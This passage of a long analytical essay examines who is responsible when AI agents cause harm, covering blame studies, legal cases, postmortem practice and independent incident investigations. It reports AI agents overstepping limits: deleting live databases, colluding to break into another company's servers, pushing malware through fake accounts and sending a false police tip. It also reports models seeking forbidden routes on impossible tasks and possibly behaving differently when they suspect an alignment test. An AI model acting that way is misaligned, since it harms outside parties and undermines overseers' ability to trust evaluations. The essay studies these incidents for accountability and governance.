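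The confession was also the part of the story that spread most widely. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* took its headline from the confession, though the article warned against treating the text as real understanding. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and mentioned neither the key nor the recovery. The model that wrote the summary had no stake in the matter, yet someone who read only that summary would blame the agent alone.

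### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also move from a machine to a person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system and its makers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes her concern as one about excessive responsibility, so the term does not cover an operator who really did cause an accident.

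*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) ran something close to a label swap with human judges. It described harmful events involving a person and an AI, then exchanged their roles. When the AI had a medium degree of independence, the role mattered most, but people still blamed a human more than an AI for playing the same part. In the role that drew more blame, the average rating was 94 for a human and 74 for an AI, compared with 50 and 26 in the other role.

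Blaming an AI may not help a person much. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decisions equally whether the decision-maker had followed advice from an AI or a human, but they held those who had followed the AI more responsible.

Amazon's outages show how hard it can be to judge a real case. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported that the company held a meeting in March after a series of failures on its website and app. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It blamed an engineering team's "user error", which its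 systems had allowed to spread further than it should have.

The Financial Times also reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon called this a user error as well.

"User error" could be accurate in both cases. An engineer who lets an agent change a live system without adequate checks has made a mistake, and Amazon accepted that its systems had made one error worse. But the phrase leaves out what the tool did, and Amazon has an interest in the wording because it sells that tool. The reference could have been deleted to correct an early guess or to protect the product. The document's edit history, the reason given for the change and the logs of the affected systems would help show which, but outsiders have none of them.

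Nolan also describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who voluntarily took the blame after Claude Code deleted a live database holding years of course data. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. He could have chosen to give the agent less freedom. An engineer who wrote the same sentence, but whose employer required the use of an agent and left no time to review its work, could deserve much less of the blame.

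## Responsibility for the action and for the account

"Who was responsible?" can have several correct answers, depending on what the person asking wants to know. Two engineers can both help cause the loss of a database but deserve different amounts of blame. Their customers might sue the engineers' companies instead of either engineer, because the companies would have the money to pay.

### Five senses of "responsible"

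Something is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and in this sense a storm can be responsible for a flood. A person has a duty if they are obliged to look after something, such as a database they run, and the duty exists before anything goes wrong. An answerable person owes others the reasons for what they did. A blameworthy person deserves criticism or resentment for it, and a liable person is legally required to pay or put things right.

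One person can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. Someone who relies on a settings file that a colleague mislabelled can cause a loss without deserving blame. A company can be liable for an employee's mistake even when its managers did nothing wrong. An engineer who issues an unnecessarily broad credential has neglected a duty even if no agent ever misuses it.

Applied to the deletion in the hotel case, the five senses give these answers:

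| Sense | Model A (acting) | Model B (narrating) | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes, it issued the command | No | Yes, through the broad credential | Perhaps, if different training would have prevented the guess |
| Duty | Only in the loose sense of having a job to do | None over the database | Yes, over access, backups and supervision | To test the model and warn of known faults |
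| Answerable | Disputed | Not for the deletion | Yes | Yes, for how it trained and tested the model |
| Blameworthy | Disputed | No | Yes, if it could easily have limited the access | If it knew, or should have known, of a dangerous tendency and gave no warning |
| Liable | No, it has no property and nobody can sue it | No | Probably, to the hotels | Possibly, if its product was defective |

The operator column covers both the engineer and the company. The engineer chose the credential, but the company had made it slow to get a narrower one, and the hotels' contract is with the company.

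### Answering for the account

Model B's column is nearly empty because the table concerns the deletion. Writing "I deleted the database by mistake" is a separate event and can do its own harm. Suppose the engineer forwards that sentence to the hotels, and one of them takes it to mean that the reservations are gone for good. That hotel pays staff to phone every guest, although a backup exists. The account caused that cost, and although Model B wrote it, the company chose to send it.

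Whoever publishes a model's narrative vouches for it. The publisher can't promise that every word is true, but it must check the account and explain any errors. The company could vouch for less by stating that Model B, which did not carry out the deletion, wrote the account, and that staff confirmed the command and the time but not the reason. METR did something similar when it published findings drawn largely from AI analysis and named the sweeps its investigators had not had time to read properly.

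METR took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it is responsible for what it published about the attack. A company that investigates its own agent is responsible for both the agent's actions and its own account of them.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, long before language models used tools, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly answer. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

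1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. For some actions of learning machines, no person had that knowledge and control.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those actions, and it would be unjust to blame someone anyway.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who operates the machine accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer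 may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted that particular wait. The elevator learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its design rather than defects.

Current agents fit this description imperfectly, because a model's weights don't change during a run. But developers can't tell from the weights what a model will do, and an agent often works too fast, or too far out of sight, for anyone to step in. An agent's behavior can also change as its context grows, somewhat as the elevator's changed through learning. Mythos 5, for example, followed an instruction less often after a few turns of its own work.

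The hotel deletion is a poor example of a gap, because the engineer knew that the credential gave access to both databases and could have waited for a narrower one. The Hugging Face attack is a better example, because probably no one at OpenAI predicted that its agents would share a message board, or attack another company to defeat a check that didn't exist.

### Does anything fill the gap?

One objection is that people take on duties by choosing to deploy an agent, so they can be responsible for deploying it carelessly even if they could not control what it did next. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote. He grants that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but calls that "a different point" from responsibility for the wait.

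Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can add that careful people also cause harm. Matthias describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm may badly harm a healthy patient, yet few people would criticise the designers' choice. The duty to deploy with care therefore narrows the gap but does not close it.

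Another objection is that responsibility requires less foresight. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) discusses disasters in large organisations, such as oil spills. He argues that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure. It is enough that the executive should have known such mistakes were probable, for instance because the team had strong incentives to finish quickly.

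Matthias considered a similar idea. He wrote that knowing 97% of elevators run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that any particular one will, so the statistic doesn't help to assign responsibility. That reply is weak because, although the statistic gives nobody control over a particular error, people can use it to decide when to take precautions, and they can be held responsible for whether they took them.

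The harder problem is how broadly to describe the kind of harm. If "an agent might do something bad" counts as foresight, the foresight condition excludes nothing, because that description covers every possible incident. A sensible limit is to require a description specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "an agent may delete the wrong database" suggests a narrower credential, and "an agent with an impossible task may look for a forbidden way to score" suggests checking that the tasks are solvable and that the agents cannot get out. OpenAI could have considered both precautions without imagining a message board.

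What counts as foreseeable also changes as incidents become public. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, a 2026 article for lawyers, that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. An operator who gives an agent a powerful key today has much less excuse than one who did so before the PocketOS deletion.

Another reply to Matthias is that responsibility can be shared. Perhaps several people each had some knowledge and some control, even though no single person had enough of both. At PocketOS, for example, Crane, Railway and Cursor could each have prevented the loss.

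Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. Even where nobody deserves blame for an agent's action, someone can still have a duty to repair the damage, owe an explanation and be liable for the cost. He notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The remaining responsibility gap is mainly a lack of people to blame, which matters less to a hotel with no reservations than whether anyone will compensate it.

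### Many hands

Sharing responsibility creates what Thompson calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. This can happen even when everyone involved had plenty of control, whereas Matthias's gap arises because nobody has enough.

Thompson rejects blaming only individuals, because this can punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a leader "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences. He also rejects blaming only the organisation, because this treats its careless and careful members alike. He would hold individuals responsible if their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He examines the excuses people offer on each point.

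People often excuse an act by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is left to hold responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient act present, the outcome would not have happened without it. If the hotel's coder and checker had each issued a command that was enough to destroy the reservations, both commands would count as causes under his rule, although neither would qualify under the test for a decisive error.

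Ignorance does not excuse an operator if it is deliberate or negligent, as when the operator never looks up what a key can do. People who say they had no choice usually had choices they disliked. The hotel engineer, for example, could have waited for the narrower credential. An engineer with an impossible deadline has worse options, and whoever set the deadline bears some of the responsibility.

Thompson admits that an investigator can assign each person's share of responsibility and still find that the harm is greater than all the shares combined. For such cases, he would look at the design of the organisation and name people in advance who must watch for structural faults and get them fixed. If they fail, it is clear whom to hold to account, however many people were involved. The hotel company could make one person answerable for every credential its agents use. That person would not need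 to predict what an agent will do, so the arrangement also addresses part of Matthias's worry.

Such overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and Thompson concedes that the two can conflict. The conflict is sharp for AI agents because the developer usually knows the model best and has the most to lose from a finding against it.

### Can a model answer for itself?

If no person can answer for an agent's action, perhaps the model can. According to Matthias, calling someone responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that it is right to respond to them with attitudes such as resentment, gratitude or praise. Models readily produce explanations, so they look like better candidates for responsibility in the first sense than in the second.

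The best case for holding models answerable depends on whether they respond to reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 had said that it was authorised to attack a real company, and in Anthropic's reruns it stopped when its operator forbade access. A defender could argue that a system that says what would change its conduct, and then changes it, does much of what people expect from an answerable colleague. In the hotel run, the coder was also the only party that could see the live address and could have stopped to check.

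Mythos 5 is a much less promising example, because its answers about real-world harm changed depending on when it was asked and were a poor guide to what it did. This evidence is not decisive, because people also misreport their reasons and are still answerable for their actions.

A stronger objection is that owing an explanation involves more than producing one. The person owed it must be able to reject a bad answer, and there must be consequences if no better one comes. The hotels could demand a better explanation from Model A and get a different paragraph, but the instance that acted has nothing to lose, and after the session ends there may be no instance that remembers the complaint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for California's lawmakers, states the sceptical view bluntly: "AI are not responsible actors; they are tools".

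A model's duty to explain its actions would not cancel its operator's duty to explain them, just as an employee's duty does not cancel the employer's. Some people fear that an answerable model would excuse its operator, and the temptation to treat it that way is real. For now, the hotels can hold only people and companies responsible. An operator should include the model's explanation as evidence in its own answer, not use it as a replacement.

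Apologies raise the same dispute. When one person apologises to another, they usually admit a particular wrong as their own, express regret, promise to change and try to repair the damage. Model B's "I deleted the database by mistake" admits a wrong that was not its own. It is unknown whether any regret lies behind such words. The promise is the easiest part to assess. An apology does not change a model's weights, so "I won't do this again" depends on the operator changing the instructions or permissions, or on the developer retraining the model. An agent with the right tools could restore a backup, and this would help the hotels more than the rest of the apology.

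A ready apology may also have little to do with fault, since some models often accept blame for mistakes they did not make.

People accept apologies from companies, which have no feelings, and a company's apology can mean something because the company can keep a promise and pay for the damage. Someone might use this comparison to argue that a model's apology can count too, but it favours an apology from the operator. The model may draft the apology, and if it sends it under the company's name, the hotels can reasonably take it as the company's.

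### "The AI did it" as a legal defence

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case of a company denying responsibility for what its software said. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the discount and did not receive it.

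According to the decision, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, like any static page.

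Rivers then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answer accurate. The answer was misleading, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The link to the correct page was no defence, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

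The decision against Air Canada is narrower than its fame suggests. The airline gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used and did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The ruling also depended on the airline's lack of care, so a company that could show careful testing might have a stronger defense.

The retelling of the case also contains errors. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), another paper for California's lawmakers, reproduces a news report in which the airline calls the chatbot a "separate legal entity". In the decision, those words are Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument implied.

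The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which both analyses discuss, became law in October 2025. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, or that someone else was partly at fault.

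According to the Senate analysis, no defendant was known to have succeeded with the forbidden argument. Opponents worried that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and a late amendment clarified that it would not. TechNet, a trade group, had also predicted that the bill would impose strict liability, or liability without fault. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability.

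If the hotels sued in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, though that credential would make the argument weak. It could also blame the developer for failing to warn of a known tendency.

The law therefore rejects the conclusion of Matthias's argument as a defence, but defendants can still argue its second premise, that they could not have foreseen the harm. If every defendant proves this, the victim may get nothing. In the 2026 article *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these cases if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Under strict liability, which already covers some products and the owners of dangerous animals, the victim would receive compensation without anyone having to decide who deserved blame. However,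 careful operators would also have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

### Court cases in 2026

Courts have also started to decide who is responsible for a model's words when no customer relationship exists. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a June 9 ruling in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court disagreed and called the summaries "the defendant's own statements".

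Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, explains the ruling through the older distinction between a phone company, which is not liable for the words it carries for other people, and a newspaper, which is liable for the words it chooses. An operator that publishes a model's account of an incident resembles the newspaper, because its own system composed the text. The reasoning could apply widely if it stands. Schneier notes that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

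The American cases concern actions more than words. According to PYMNTS, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, Workday could be directly liable along with the employers, but the court did not decide whether the claims were right. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects other plaintiffs to argue that an agent was defectively designed, for example because it did not need human approval for high-stakes actions.

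Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor, reports that the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled in August that AI agents are tools and not persons. It also advises businesses that they are responsible for whatever their agents do, which goes further than the ruling as it describes it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors.

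None of these cases lets a company shift its responsibility to the software. They don't settle how to divide that responsibility between the operator and the developer, though more money may be at stake in that question.

### A police officer signs a machine's story

Police reports are the clearest existing example of a person formally vouching for a narrative that a model wrote. *AI Writes the Police Report*, by Tim Green (posting as rawveg), describes Draft One, a product from the body-camera maker Axon. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer fills in bracketed blanks, corrects mistakes and signs the report. Axon says that about 600 police departments use Draft One and that it has produced roughly 600,000 reports.

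A signed police report can help justify an arrest, and it often shapes what prosecutors and courts believe. California's SB 524, which the state's public defenders sponsored, sets conditions for reports written with AI. *Penal Code section 13663* requires police agencies to have a policy that each such report name the AI program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

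The agency must keep the model's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also record who used the AI and which video or audio the AI used. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, so an officer becomes answerable for an error in the draft only by signing a report that contains it. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the signed report to see whether a false detail came from the model or the officer.

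The signature establishes who must answer for the report, but not how carefully the officer read it. Approving a fluent draft takes less effort than writing one, and the section doesn't require agencies to measure how many errors officers miss. Draft One works from sound, so it cannot report a gesture or an object that nobody mentioned aloud, and an officer who only looks for false sentences will not notice the omission.

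Unlike the officer, who was there, the hotel engineer did not watch step 14 and has no memory to compare with Model B's account. The engineer's signature would therefore be only as reliable as the engineer's check of the account against the record. After reading the log, the engineer could honestly sign for "the agent deleted the live reservations at step 14", but would need a rerun to sign for "by mistake".

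Much of the California rule would still suit incident accounts. An operator could name the model that wrote the account, keep the first draft, list the records the model received, and have a named person sign for the facts they checked.

### Whom workers blame

A September 2026 survey tested how people assign blame when nobody has checked a model's text. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that TRADESAFE, a company that sells safety equipment, questioned 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Each read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. The procedure was randomly described as written by a person, drafted by an AI and reviewed by someone, or drafted by an AI with no review.

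| Who wrote the procedure | Blamed company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
| A person | 49% |
| AI, with review | 39% |

In the version with no review, the 56% split equally between leadership and the safety department. Only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document, so these workers did not treat the nearest person as a moral crumple zone.

If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 171 people, and differences of up to about 10 points could easily be due to chance. The 17-point difference between reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is probably real, but the 7-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human one may be chance. The workers therefore seem to have cared more about whether anyone had checked the AI's text than about whether an AI had written it. Review may also have moved some of the blame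 to the reviewer.

The survey measured opinions about an invented accident, and its sponsor has a commercial interest in workplace safety. It shows whom workers would blame but doesn't establish who would deserve the blame. The same respondents, though, described workplaces where the question could easily arise. Only 18% said their employer had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in safety documents written with AI, and 20% had seen a bad outcome they linked to such an error, most often a near miss.

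Respondents also disagreed about whether anyone checked AI-drafted documents. Among company leaders, 74% said someone independently reviewed them before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The groups may work for different companies or define "independent" differently. But if the safety professionals are right, some leaders are sincerely reporting reviews that never took place.

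## The postmortem and who controls it

A signature shows who vouches for an account, but someone still has to decide which questions the account answers and who sees the evidence. Software companies usually settle this in a postmortem, a written investigation of what happened in an incident, why, and what will change. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a handbook by Google engineers on keeping large computer systems running, advises teams to decide in advance which incidents require a postmortem. Its list includes any loss of data, so the hotel deletion would require one even if an agent had already apologised frankly for it.

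### The blameless tradition

John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made the best-known case for the "blameless" postmortem in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). In such a postmortem, engineers who contributed to a failure describe in detail what they did, saw, expected and assumed, and the company does not punish them for it. Allspaw argued on practical grounds that engineers who fear punishment leave out details, so managers learn less about how the work is done and the same failure becomes more likely. He also held that an action that looks foolish afterwards usually made sense to the person at the time, and that an investigator should find out why.

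Google's engineers took the same view: "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes." In the hotel case, a blameless postmortem would give the company something to change by recording that the credential gave access to both databases and that a narrower one took longer to arrange, rather than calling the engineer careless.

The promise covers staff inside the company. The hotels never agreed to it, and they can still demand an explanation and compensation.

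### When the actor is a model

A model has no job to lose, so a promise not to punish it gives it no obvious reason to be more candid. Neutral questions are still worth asking, since at least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acknowledged far fewer of its listed actions when a question mentioned responsibility.

Google's remark about people doesn't apply to models either, because a developer can retrain a model and an operator can replace it. A postmortem that omits the model's conduct may therefore omit something the company could fix. When Anthropic withdrew its early explanation of its own break-ins, it named two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. It then searched its training for the source of the bias, which it would have had no reason to do if its investigation had stopped at the faulty test set-up. It found no single root cause, but more alignment training reduced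 biased reasoning on a separate test.

The opposite mistake is to put all the blame on the model. The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A sensible postmortem would describe the model's faults plainly and reserve blameless treatment for the people who set up the tests, because the practice exists to protect their candour.

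Allspaw's advice to see events as the actor saw them also needs care when an AI does the analysis. Some of METR's analysis agents adopted the attackers' point of view so fully that they excused obvious deception. In the hotel case, an investigator needs to know what was in the coder's context at step 11, but also needs to judge the coder's guess against what it could have checked.

When a model writes the postmortem, engineers also lose some of what they would have learned by working out what went wrong, because the model can produce a fluent draft before anyone on the team has thought about it. Google's engineers warn that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." At the hotel company, people should at least write the part about what will change, because Model B cannot commit the company to anything.

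### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, shows how much a postmortem depends on the terms set for its investigators. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period to be studied, June 26 to July 13. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, were originally to have two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

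The agreed questions covered what happened and part of why, but not what will change. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes, nor did they examine how training had produced the behaviour. The date range excluded the message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, as well as the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. Readers can therefore learn a lot about how the agents cooperated during one week in July, but they must rely on OpenAI's account of whether it has dealt with the cause.

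Six of the seven questions came from an outline METR had already published for such investigations. The agreement left out the outline's questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on whether the test had contributed to the misconduct. That was a fair question, since many of the tasks were impossible, but it was also the one most likely to shift some responsibility away from the model.

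OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Outsiders cannot verify that statement, but it is far more useful than leaving redactions undisclosed.

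METR's only payment was $400,000 in API credits, which covered the analysis itself and so were a weaker inducement than a fee would have been. The wish to be invited back was a stronger pressure. METR acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

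OpenAI's cooperation counts in its favour. After METR noted in its drafts that the data had gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and the investigators substantially revised their findings. If OpenAI had wanted only a favourable report, it could have stopped after the first two days.

### Access and the right to publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows that investigators can see a great deal and still be unable to publish it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic gave METR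 much wider access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

| METR's work | What the investigators could use | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | Non-public information | Verbatim reasoning beyond thirty excerpts, some background on the main model |
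| Part of Anthropic's risk report | One internal report | Anything, including the whole review | Nothing |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic | Wide internal access | Non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Only the work at OpenAI was an incident investigation. In the November study, METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted material. The right to disclose this matters because readers could otherwise mistake a conclusion based on secret evidence for one with little evidence.

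The terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins look better than those at OpenAI. According to Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic announced these terms on September 9, and METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

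Anthropic also published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. Anyone can compare the company's account with the transcript, which reduces the need to trust any investigator. OpenAI's transcripts remain private.

### One incident, two reports

AISI and Anthropic both bore some responsibility when Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during a UK government security test. AISI had run the test with internet access switched on, and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a first report on August 4, about a week after the events.

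On October 23 each organisation published its own analysis. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's as independent, but according to Järviniemi and colleagues, the two organisations shared and discussed findings, and a few researchers on each side could study the unredacted transcripts. Agreement between the analyses is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had never spoken. Separate reports still let readers see where the organisations differ.

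Both organisations appear partly at fault. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that a mistake in the test's instructions had prohibited the intended solution, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. Anthropic still called the episode "a serious failure of alignment." XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) cites AISI's finding that Mythos 5 tried to attack through the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with the faulty instructions.

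Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved better, but they explain it differently. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
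| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised a test of their alignment and behaved accordingly. The possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models.

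Each side has a reasonable case. Anthropic can vary its training and observe the effect, which AISI cannot do. In Anthropic's September study, extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning. But less biased reasoning on a test does not show that the model would attack real people less often, and a model that recognises tests might do well on that one too. Both explanations could be partly true.

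Comparing only the runs in which a model showed no suspicion wouldn't reliably settle the matter, because models don't always write down what they suspect. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of answers that it was a test of alignment, but it had raised the idea itself in 2% of runs. Some of the difference may come from the question, which prompted the model to think about the purpose.

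When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of zero may reflect a lack of opportunity more than restraint. The Claude models' reasons are more encouraging, though a model that believed someone was testing its alignment might well give the same reasons.

Estimates of the improvement also depend on who designed the test. When Anthropic replicated its own earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's challenges, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither figure is wrong. But a postmortem that quoted only AISI's figure would make the problem look almost solved. AISI is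 giving METR the transcripts and other access for an independent review.

### A false tip to the police

A developer may also misjudge how much an incident matters to the people it affected. In October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* describes a July incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

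Anthropic described the overall impact of the actions as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Its description and the police's complaint can both be right. A spam label may have prevented any harm, but the police could not look for harm they did not know about. A transcript can show that an agent submitted a form, but only the police can find out whether a detective spent an afternoon on it. An investigator should therefore ask the affected people about the consequences before the company publicly describes the impact.

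### What companies must report

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from voluntary disclosures and independent research. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, treats this as a sign of gaps in the law, since several jurisdictions already required some reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. The definition mostly covers death, bodily injury and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents broke into another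 company but nobody was hurt, fell below the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline helps only when an incident counts as critical and the developer knows about it. A deadline that starts at discovery gives developers no reason to search harder for incidents like Anthropic's fourth break-in, which went unnoticed for months.

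The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. But as GovAI points out, the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable whether it covers an attack carried out mostly by a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

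US federal policy has relied on requests and guidance. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook that asks companies to share information about AI security incidents voluntarily, so a company that declines keeps control of the account of what happened. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended adding AI to the government's guidance on responding to cyberattacks.

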